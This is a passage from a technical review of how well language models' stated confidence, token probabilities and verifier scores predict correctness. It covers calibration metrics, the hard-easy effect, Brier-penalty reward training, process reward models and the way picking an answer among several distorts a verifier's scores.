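|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | −0.03 |
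| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.48 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than its constant. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, a user would have done about as well knowing only the model's accuracy as taking its stated confidence at face value. The volunteer had the highest skill score, though one person answering 200 questions is a small sample.

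A good skill score on this test partly reflects the ability to tell the four kinds of question apart. A model that gives high confidence on calculations and low confidence on kiosks will score well even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones within either group. On the unknowable questions, models tended to give 25% confidence but were right far more often, so the facts may have been easier to guess than they look.

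More reasoning may improve a model's Brier score, where lower is better. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. These differences are weak evidence, because scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.016. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was among the newest models but did worse than some older ones.

### Hard and easy questions

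Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick whichever gives the most striking result. The models' average confidence was 88% and their average accuracy was 79%.

The models were overconfident on questions that were hard for them and underconfident on easy ones. On logic puzzles from the Law School Admission Test, Llama-3.1-8B was right 34% of the time with an average confidence of 89%. OpenAI's o3 was right on 97% of the same puzzles with an average confidence of 82%, and on 98% of SAT reading questions with an average confidence of 76%. Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect, and they have found it in people since the 1970s.

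To study the effect more closely, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a question set whose difficulty they could control. Each question gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability. For the one-year margin, average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

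#### How a flat score produces the effect

Any score that varies less than accuracy will produce this pattern, without any special bias about hard questions. Suppose that average confidence on questions with accuracy a is m + k·a. Then

overconfidence = m + k·a − a = m − (1 − k)·a.

If k is below 1, overconfidence grows as the questions get harder. If confidence is constant, k is 0 and overconfidence rises by one point for every point that accuracy falls. If k is 1, overconfidence doesn't change with difficulty.

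Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty, defining difficulty as 1 minus the best achievable probability of being right. The models' guesses were almost as good as possible, so this slope is approximately 1 − k, where k is the change in confidence divided by the change in accuracy. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five models they classed as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models, which means confidence moved about 83% as far as accuracy in the reasoning models and only about 27% as far in the chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, almost exactly the slope of 1 that constant confidence would give.

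The hard-easy effect on LifeEval thus amounts to confidence that responds too little to difficulty. This is still a fault, because it is clear from the question that guessing within one year is harder than guessing within 20. Confidence may have responded better in some reasoning models because they had memorized the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in 50–72% of the answers from o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found them in only one of 751 answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a slope of 0.18, so memorization does not explain the whole advantage.

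Luck can also create a hard-easy effect if the tester uses the model's own results to decide which questions are hard. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on every kind of question and always says 0.8. If the tester divides the questions into sets of 25, the model's accuracy will vary by chance from set to set, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If the tester then labels the low-scoring sets hard and the high-scoring sets easy, the model will look overconfident on the hard sets and underconfident on the easy ones, although it is perfectly calibrated. LifeEval avoids this problem because it uses the life tables to determine how difficult each question is.

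Overconfidence depends on difficulty, so the average gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy depends on the mix of questions. The same models would have shown a smaller gap, or even underconfidence, on a test with more SAT questions and fewer logic puzzles.

### What stated confidence tracks

A model's stated confidence might reflect how likely its answer is to be right, or how ready it is to stand by the answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested this in two stages. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what would follow. It then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know".

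Kumaran calculated two AUROCs for each score, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would give it. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format, stated confidence had an AUROC that was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision whether to give the answer than for correctness. Token probability had no reliable gap between the two AUROCs. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, token probability had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 for correctness, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence.

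A gap like this can arise even if stated confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated score is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model gives its answer whenever the score is above 0.5. The score predicts perfectly whether the model answers, with an AUROC of 1. Its AUROC for correctness is only 0.83, because some answers scored 0.8 are wrong and some scored 0.3 are right. This gap of 0.17 is about the size Kumaran measured.

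Kumaran recognised this objection and ran a further test on the models that did not reason first. He removed the part of each model's stated confidence that was predictable from token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but did not predict correctness (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit that is separate from the evidence for the answer.

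The test shows that part of stated confidence is linked to the decision and unrelated to correctness, but not what that part is. A model could have a single internal estimate of whether its answer is right, with some random error. If both the stated confidence and the decision depended on that estimate, they would share its error, and the test would give the same result. Stated confidence would then be a poor estimate of correctness rather than an estimate of something else. Either way, a user learns little about correctness from the part of stated confidence that token probability does not explain.

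An earlier study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), supports the same conclusion. In four models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than calibrated token probability did, but it still helped predict when a model would abstain. Kumaran also found this pattern in four reasoning models, except that stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

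Stated confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones well on some questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions and found that stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937. Scoring each answer by its agreement with three further samples gave lower AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790. The models made only nine and eight errors, so these figures are uncertain. Kumaran's questions were much harder for the models he tested, which may partly explain why his results differ.

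#### Consistency and correctness

In the study by Meyer and colleagues, one model made nine errors and the other made eight. In four of the nine and two of the eight, all the samples gave the same wrong answer, so agreement between samples could not reveal those mistakes.

Training can teach a model to rely on the same signal. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They defined accuracy as the probability the model gave to the correct option, and used a probe to read the prediction from the model's activations. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's predictions correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on topics left out of the training data.

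Yax and colleagues then checked whether the predictions followed accuracy or consistency. With M options, they measured consistency as

1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the option probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.94 and the other three 0.02 each. Its consistency is 0.79. If the favoured option is wrong, its accuracy is only 0.02.

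On arithmetic questions similar to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics it had not trained on, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to following consistency when Yax and colleagues tested them on science and medicine. The models seem to learn how well they do on familiar kinds of question, and otherwise rely on how concentrated their probabilities are. Relying on concentration works reasonably well when a model is usually right, but it misses errors the model makes consistently.

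#### Does confidence depend on the reasoning?

In vision-language models, stated confidence depends only partly on the reasoning that comes before it. Yang and colleagues replaced parts of Qwen3-VL-4B's output and found that its reasoning affected its confidence more than its answer or its description of the image did. Replacing the answer often left confidence almost unchanged. Confidence hardly changed in about 40% of comparisons when they replaced the description, but in only 18–23% when they replaced the reasoning.

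A change in confidence is useful only if it goes in the right direction, and the model did poorly on this measure. Yang and colleagues prepared pairs of outputs that differed only by a single error in the description, reasoning or answer. The model's average confidence was only 0.059 higher for the versions without the error. They also looked for places where the model expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". Its confidence then changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases and showed no general tendency to fall.

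### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and learns from a reward. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty. If C is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

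reward = Y − (C − Y)².

A right answer with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − (C − p)² − p(1 − p).

This is highest when C = p, where it equals p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

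The log score would not work here, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with a confidence of 0.5, would have an expected reward of 0.5 − ln 2 = −0.19. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from some questions to create uncertainty. Accuracy was nearly the same with the new reward (62.1%) as with the ordinary one (63.0%). For the model with ordinary training, the table also includes scores from its token probability and from a separate classifier trained to predict its errors.

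| Score | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Token probability, ordinary reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, most of the improvement came from lowering confidence to the right average level. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have scored 0.235. Token probability ranked the answers slightly better than the trained confidence did, so recalibrating token probability might have achieved much the same result without new training. The new reward had a clearer advantage on the other question sets, where it gave the best ranking, but its average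 ECE of 0.21 was still too high for a user to treat the scores as probabilities. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the method reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10.

#### The problem of starting with high confidence

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, argue that this kind of training depends too much on the confidence values the model already uses. They sampled answers from three open models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, although many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward values the model tries. If a model states a certain value with probability π, the push towards or away from that value is

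π × (expected reward for that value − average expected reward).

A value the model uses once in 1,000 answers therefore gets very little push, even if it would earn a much higher reward.

When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve during training. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, the trained model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence by only 9.7%. The same lack of variation in confidence produces the hard-easy effect. This criticism has limits, however, because the trained model's AUROC across eight mathematics benchmarks was 0.82, compared with 0.72 before training.

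Wang and colleagues propose an extra stage before reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to use the whole range of confidence values. For each training question they sample 50 answers and set a target for each:

target = ½ × share of the 50 answers that are right + ½ × Y.

If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target confidence of 0.8 and the wrong ones 0.3. The average target is still 0.6, the model's accuracy, but right answers now have a higher target than wrong ones. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value. It learns the confidence from all the examples but the reasoning only from those with right answers, so that it doesn't copy mistakes.

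Adding this stage reduced the average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on eight sets of other questions. AUROC rose by 0.04 and 0.02, respectively. The stage also improved four other methods of confidence training. Calibration error is still large on unfamiliar tasks, though.

#### Lower calibration error without better checking

Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, extended the Brier reward to vision-language models. Their models state one confidence for what they see in the image and another for their reasoning. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

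2 · visual · reasoning / (visual + reasoning),

which stays close to the lower of the two. A visual confidence of 0.3 and a reasoning confidence of 0.9 give 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.6. Because the training data had no labels for whether the model had seen the image correctly, Xiao and colleagues used a substitute. They rewarded high visual confidence when hiding most of the image strongly changed the model's predictions and when the model gave high probabilities to the words of its description. Across 13 benchmarks, the ECE of Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 0.421 to 0.098, and its AUROC rose from 0.524 to 0.763.

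Yang and colleagues then tested this trained model with their pairs of outputs. The average difference in confidence between versions with and without an error was 0.053, slightly less than the 0.059 before training. Replacing the reasoning now left confidence almost unchanged in 34–48% of comparisons, up from 18–23%. The rise in AUROC shows that the model had become better at predicting which answers would be right, but it may have done this by learning to recognise difficult questions and images without getting better at checking its own work. Such confidence helps a system decide which questions to send to a person, but it is less useful for choosing between two answers to the same question.

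### Long answers, one claim at a time

A biography or report may be mostly right and still contain several errors, so a single confidence score for the whole text is little help in deciding which parts to trust. A tester can divide the text into claims, get a confidence score for each, and check each claim against a reliable source. The tester can then apply the usual calibration diagrams and metrics to the claims.

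The source will neither support nor contradict some claims, and how the tester counts them can change the result. Suppose a source supports 70 of 100 claims, contradicts 10 and doesn't mention the other 20. Accuracy is 70% if the tester counts the unmentioned claims as wrong and 87.5% if the tester leaves them out. An average confidence of 0.87 would look much too high against the first figure and about right against the second.

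If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the claims in a biography can be wrong for that one reason, so the bootstrap should resample whole biographies instead of single claims.

Meyer and colleagues checked 100 biography claims, each with a confidence stated by a model. Confidence was only modestly higher for claims the evidence supported than for claims it contradicted. In the same study, though, stated confidence on short trivia answers separated right from wrong very well. The sample is small and the check was exploratory, but it suggests that good results on short questions may not carry over to individual facts in a long text.

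### How often a model guesses

Equally well-calibrated models can differ in how often they give a wrong answer when they could have abstained. A common measure of guessing is the share of wrong answers, rather than abstentions, among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly.

Suppose two models produce the same answers and scores for 100 questions. Sixty answers have a confidence of 0.9, and 54 of them are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.2, and eight are right. Both models are perfectly calibrated, but one gives every answer and the other abstains when its confidence is below 0.5.

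| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every answer | 62 | 38 | 0 | 100% |
| Abstains below 0.5 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 13% |

If the second model gave its 60 answers a confidence of 1 instead of 0.9, its guessing rate would still be 13%, but it would be overconfident. So a low guessing rate doesn't guarantee good calibration, or vice versa.

In Kumaran's tests, models that answered without reasoning first abstained on 6% to 83% of questions, depending on the model and question set. Removing a cautionary sentence from the prompt lowered the rate. Every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, but only by 3 to 22 percentage points. A model that abstains often may therefore be withholding many correct answers.

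*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models did not use their stated confidence to decide when to abstain as the penalty for errors rose. This is compatible with Kumaran's results, because confidence can predict which answers a model will withhold under one set of instructions even if the model fails to raise its cut-off when the penalty rises.

Abstentions also complicate calibration tests, because leaving them out changes the set of answers scored. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat a refusal as a random answer with a confidence of 25%, so that a model can't improve its score by refusing hard questions. But GPT-5 Nano failed to give a usable answer in 18.7% of cases, and most refusals in the test came from questions about the wording of books, which models often declined for copyright reasons, so those refusals are little evidence of what the models knew. Michael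 and colleagues left out 54 replies such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure", which removed some cases where a model expressed doubt. To measure calibration and abstention separately, a tester can require an answer and a confidence for every question, then run the same questions again with permission to abstain.

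## Testing the scores that verifiers give

A verifier scores an existing answer, often from a different model. Developers use these scores to pick the best of several answers, to abandon solutions that are going wrong, and to estimate how accurate a model is. Picking the best answer only requires the scores to rank answers well. The other uses require each score to be meaningful on its own, and its meaning depends on how the verifier was trained.

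| Verifier | What it learned from | What its score refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Solution classifier | Complete solutions labelled right or wrong | The chance that this solution is correct |
| Process reward model | Partial solutions, labelled by how often they lead to a right answer or by whether the latest step is right | The chance that the solution will end correctly, or that the step is right |
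| Preference reward model | Pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred | How an answer compares with other answers to that prompt |
| Language model asked for a grade | Often nothing specific to the task | Nothing definite, unless the prompt defines the scale |

A tester can treat a solution classifier's score like any other confidence, but should check the base rate of correct solutions in the classifier's training data. If half of those solutions were correct, the scores fit a generator (the model that writes the answers) that is right half the time. For a generator that is right 80% of the time, the scores will usually be too low.

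A process reward model's score can mean the probability that the steps so far are correct or the probability that the final answer will be correct, and these can differ a lot. For example, a half-finished solution may contain no mistakes but have only a 30% chance of ending correctly if a weak model finishes it.

### Preference scores

A preference reward model gives each answer a number r of any size. Developers usually train it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

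P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B),

where σ is the same function as in Platt scaling. For each pair, training reduces the penalty −ln σ(r_preferred − r_rejected). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, only the gap between the two scores matters. Adding 10 to the scores of all the answers to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the penalty, and the amount added can differ from prompt to prompt.

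Suppose two right answers to an easy question have scores of 1 and 2, and two wrong answers to a hard question have scores of 4 and 5. Both pairs have a gap of 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scored answer in each pair with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If people do prefer it 73% of the time, the model fits the data perfectly, even though both wrong answers score higher than both right ones. The same network scores answers to every prompt, which probably limits such shifts between prompts in practice, but comparisons within a prompt can't rule them out.

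One direct test of the predicted preferences is whether people prefer the higher-scored answer 73% of the time when the scores differ by 1. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models in a similar way, by asking which position holds the best of the four responses to each prompt in the RewardBench 2 benchmark. But the best response may still be wrong, and people sometimes prefer a well-written wrong answer to a clumsy right one.

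To test calibration for correctness, the tester has to grade some answers, fit a map from reward score to the probability of being correct, and check the map on other graded answers. A single map works only if a given score corresponds to about the same probability for every prompt. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, warn that the relationship between score and probability can vary between prompts and subjects. Subtracting the average score of a prompt's answers removes the arbitrary constant, but also any sign that all the answers are bad.

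Dughmi and colleagues avoid the problem by using reward scores only to rank answers. Their method generates answers in growing batches and sends the top-ranked ones to an exact check, such as running a program on hidden tests, until one passes. They tested it on problems where the generator had produced at least one right answer, and compared it with the fixed plan that used the least computation while also always finding a right answer. On average, the fixed plan used 2.9 times as much computation on competition mathematics and 5.5 times as much on programming. Many tasks have no exact check, however, so the decision depends more on the score.

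### Testing the score of an unfinished solution

A partial solution has no final answer to check, so the tester estimates its chance of success by completing it many times. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) had a generator write eight solutions to each question. They cut each solution off after every step and had the same generator complete each partial solution eight times. If six of the eight completions reach the right answer, the target score for that step is 0.75.

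The target is itself uncertain: if the true chance of success p is 0.5, its standard error is 0.18 with eight completions and 0.13 with 16. With N completions, even a perfect score would have a mean squared error of p(1 − p)/N against the target, or 0.031 for p = 0.5 and N = 8. The tester can estimate this sampling error from the observed share q as q(1 − q)/(N − 1) and subtract it from the measured mean squared error. Sampling affects the ECE less, because the errors largely cancel when averaged over many partial solutions with similar scores.

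Another way is to keep the counts and work out which success rates could have produced them. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) does this with a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If all success rates are considered equally likely before the trials, six successes in eight give a 95% range of 0.40 to 0.93 for the true rate. Even after eight successes in eight, there is a 13% chance that the true rate is below 0.8.

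More completions reduce this error but do not make up for having few questions, so confidence intervals should still come from resampling whole questions.

### Overestimated chances of success

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a leading small process reward model, on solutions from six generators. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems similar to those the verifier was trained on, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which supplied 60 harder ones. The table shows the ECE before and after they recalibrated the scores.

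| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

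Nearly all the error came from scores that were too high. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates accounted for 97% of the mean squared error. Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker generators and harder problems. The ECE results on MATH500 support the claim about weaker generators, since the two Llama models without special reasoning training had the largest errors. On AIME the order was roughly reversed, and the weakest generator had the smallest error. The verifier may have scored its solutions low because their mistakes were obvious, while the stronger models' wrong solutions may have looked sound.

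A process reward model takes as input the question and the steps so far, but not which model will finish the solution. It therefore gives the same steps the same score whether a strong or a weak generator will continue from them. Ordinary recalibration can lower all the scores for a weak generator, but it still gives the same adjusted score to every partial solution with the same raw score.

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned a small part of the verifier on partial solutions to 500 other MATH problems, so that the correction could depend on the question and the step. They also made it predict three values, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. For the quantile β, the penalty for a prediction r when the observed share is q is

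β · (q − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β) · (r − q) if it is too high.

With β = 0.1, the loss is nine times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate of the same size. Training therefore lowers this prediction until only about 10% of the observed shares lie below it. The ECEs in the table use the middle quantile.

The repair reduced the average ECE from 0.168 to 0.108 on MATH500 and from 0.377 to 0.069 on AIME. Llama-3.2-1B's ECE of 0.004 on AIME is easy to reach because the model solved only 0.4% of the problems on a single try. Scoring every answer close to zero would give about as low an ECE.

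#### What the overestimates cost

Calibrated scores matter when a system decides how many answers to generate. If each try succeeds with probability p, the number of tries needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, the system needs 44 tries if p is 0.1 but only two if p is 0.9. If the verifier gives 0.9 when p is actually 0.1, the system stops after two tries and has a 19% chance of having a right answer.

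Park and colleagues used this formula to set the number of answers to generate, up to 64. With the raw scores, Llama-3.1-8B generated about one answer per MATH500 question and reached 46.7% accuracy, the same as without a verifier. With the repaired scores and the cautious 10% quantile, it reached 62.2% using 36% of the full budget, compared with 64.4% when it generated all 64 answers every time.

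### Later work on step scores

Separately predicted quantiles sometimes put the 80% value below the 70% value. To prevent this, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, replaced the three separate quantiles with a full quantile curve that never decreases. They fitted it with optimal transport, a method for turning one distribution into another. For the same verifier and six generators on AIME, the average ECE was 0.66 for raw scores, 0.48 for quantile regression and 0.32 for the new method.

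These figures don't show that the new method beats the original repair, because Ma and colleagues compared it with a simplified version of quantile regression that trained only one layer on top of the verifier. Their raw AIME errors were also much larger than those of Park and colleagues, so results from the two papers are hard to compare. Their MATH500 results include questions used for fitting. They also found that their method could not fix a verifier that ranked solutions poorly, and that sampling error in the targets did the most harm when success was rare.

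*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) introduced BetaPRM, which predicts a Beta distribution instead of a single number. The mean is the step score, and a second value describes how certain that score is. Training uses the numbers of successes and attempts rather than only their ratio, so 3 successes in 4 attempts and 12 in 16 carry different weights.

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a step score into two parts:

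score − chance for the current generator
= (score − chance for the generator behind the labels) + (chance for the generator behind the labels − chance for the current generator).

Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.80 at a point from which the generator that produced its training labels would succeed 75% of the time, and the current generator would succeed 40% of the time. The verifier's own error is 0.05, and the change of generator adds 0.35. More training data of the same kind can reduce the 0.05 but not the 0.35.

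BayesianPRM combines several predictions for each partial solution. It gives more weight to those that best fit the counts in held-out data, then shifts weight towards the lower predictions. On four sets of questions about images, with 16 completions per partial solution, its average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard process reward model. The shift corrects for overestimation, so it could worsen calibration when the current generator is stronger than the one used to produce the labels.

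In the same test, BetaPRM had a higher ECE (0.286) than the standard model but was slightly better at picking one of 16 answers, getting 55.7% right compared with 55.0%. BayesianPRM got 56.5% right, and majority voting without a verifier got 54.3%. A large improvement in calibration can therefore come with a small improvement in the answers a system picks.

### Grades from a language model

A language model that grades solutions may use only the top of the scale. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B to rate pairs of solutions from 0 to 10. It gave nearly every solution a 10. At each rating, about half the solutions were right, so recalibration could not have made the ratings useful for finding errors.

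Garg and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning and rate both solutions. They turned each rating v into a probability p = 0.1 + 0.08v and rewarded the model with the log score, ln p for a right solution and ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. The trained verifier used much more of the rating scale, and the share of right solutions at each rating came much closer to the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

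The conversion keeps p between 0.1 and 0.9, which prevents enormous penalties but slightly distorts the scale. For a solution with an 80% chance of being right, the rating with the highest expected reward is 8.75, not 8. Ratings divided by ten should therefore be mildly overconfident at the top of the scale and mildly underconfident at the bottom, even if training works perfectly.

The new ratings helped the system decide when to try again. It generated two answers and produced more only if the verifier rejected both. When few tries were allowed, this was more accurate than majority voting, which can't reject an answer that all the attempts share.

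### Checking claims against a database

Some verifiers look up facts instead of judging an answer's plausibility. Polat and colleagues extracted formulas, crystal structures and energies from four models' answers about chemicals and materials and checked them against reference databases. As a prediction of correctness, the share of checked claims that passed had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence on the same answers. Recalibration reduced the verifier's ECE to 0.060, but it might have improved stated confidence as well, so the raw figures are the fairer comparison.

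A database check can miss most errors of a particular kind. During correction, the verifier caught 82% of wrong molecular formulas but only 19% of wrong formation energies, mostly because it failed to extract the values. A good ECE on checked claims gives no information about claims the verifier never checked.

The reference value can also be the wrong standard. A simple check flagged 116 band gaps, a property that determines how a material conducts electricity, as errors. But 107 of them were correct experimental values that differed from the database only because it held values calculated by a method known to underestimate band gaps. Polat and colleagues graded the answers directly against reference data, because using the verifier's verdicts as labels would have hidden its mistakes.

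### How picking an answer changes what its score means

A verifier can be calibrated on randomly chosen answers and badly overconfident on the answers it picks. Suppose a model always answers half the questions correctly and always answers the other half wrongly. A verifier scores each answer independently and gives a high score to 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it calls a high score 0.8 and a low score 0.2, it is perfectly calibrated on random answers, since

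P(right | high) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Now the model answers each question five times, and the system picks an answer with a high score if there is one. On a question the model can answer, the chance of at least one high score is 1 − 0.2⁵, or almost 1. On a question it always gets wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67, because the verifier has five opportunities to make a mistake. A high-scored pick is therefore right with probability

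1.00 / (1.00 + 0.67) = 0.60.

| Answers per question | Share of high-scored picks that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 60% |
| 20 | 50% |

The verifier's AUROC also falls, from 0.80 on random answers to 0.66 on answers picked from five. Picking does not improve accuracy here, because the answers to each question are either all right or all wrong.

The effect comes from differences between questions. If the model were instead right half the time on every question, independently on each try, a high-scoring answer picked from five would still be right 80% of the time, and accuracy would rise from 50% to 78%. Real questions lie between these extremes. The verifier would avoid the problem if its scores were calibrated separately for each question, but the scores would then have to reflect how hard each question is for the generator.

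*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives a real example. A small language model answered school mathematics problems 32 times each and was right on 20.9% of tries. When a perfect verifier picked the answer, accuracy was 77.2%, which is the share of problems with at least one right answer among the 32. When 10% of the verdicts were flipped at random, accuracy fell to 53.1%. Although 90% of this verifier's verdicts were correct, by Bayes' rule a randomly chosen accepted answer would be right only 70% of the time, so it too was much less reliable on the answers it picked. Majority voting reached 45.5%, and a verifier that checked only the format reached 21.3%, about the same as picking at random.

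For a question on which each try is right with probability p, let the verifier accept a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An accepted answer is right with probability

s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

With more tries, the system is more likely to find an answer it accepts, but its accuracy on that question can't rise above this value. With p = 0.1, s = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the limit is 31%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that systems with small budgets behave almost as if the verifier never accepted a wrong answer, but that the limit constrains systems with large budgets.

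A verifier must therefore be tested on the answers it picks. For each test question, the tester generates as many answers as the real system will, has the verifier pick one, and grades that answer. A recalibration map for picked answers should also be fitted to picked answers, each chosen from that same number of generated answers.

#### Choosing between verifiers

The choice of wrong answers in a test can also make a worse verifier look best. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared two tests for choosing a verifier of statements about videos. In one, the wrong statements denied an event. In the other, they matched the right statements more closely in content. Choosing by the denial test always led to a verifier that scored 82% on that test and kept most of that accuracy without seeing the video. That verifier picked the right answer from five about 48% of the time, compared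 with 53% for a verifier chosen on matched statements.

A verifier may also improve accuracy by solving the question itself and picking the answer that matches its own. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates this from real selection by measuring how much the verifier gains from seeing the candidate answers. The weakest of five verifiers gained most, and weak verifiers were also swayed by the order of the answers. If the verifier is the better solver, the system could cut costs by asking it directly.

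### Verifiers that share the generator's errors

A generator and verifier trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Suppose a generator unrelated to the verifier is right 60% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. An accepted answer is then right 87% of the time. If the verifier accepts 50% of the wrong answers from a related generator with the same accuracy, that figure falls to 73%. A test on the unrelated generator would not reveal this drop.

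Two models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, accounted for this when they compared 18 models from six families. For each pair, they used the other models' results to estimate how hard every question was and how often both models should fail if their errors were otherwise unrelated. If each model fails on 10% of some easy questions, both should fail on about 1%. They counted the shared failures beyond the expected number, with more weight on easy questions. A second measure counted how often two models chose the same wrong option, after allowing for how likely the other models were to choose it.

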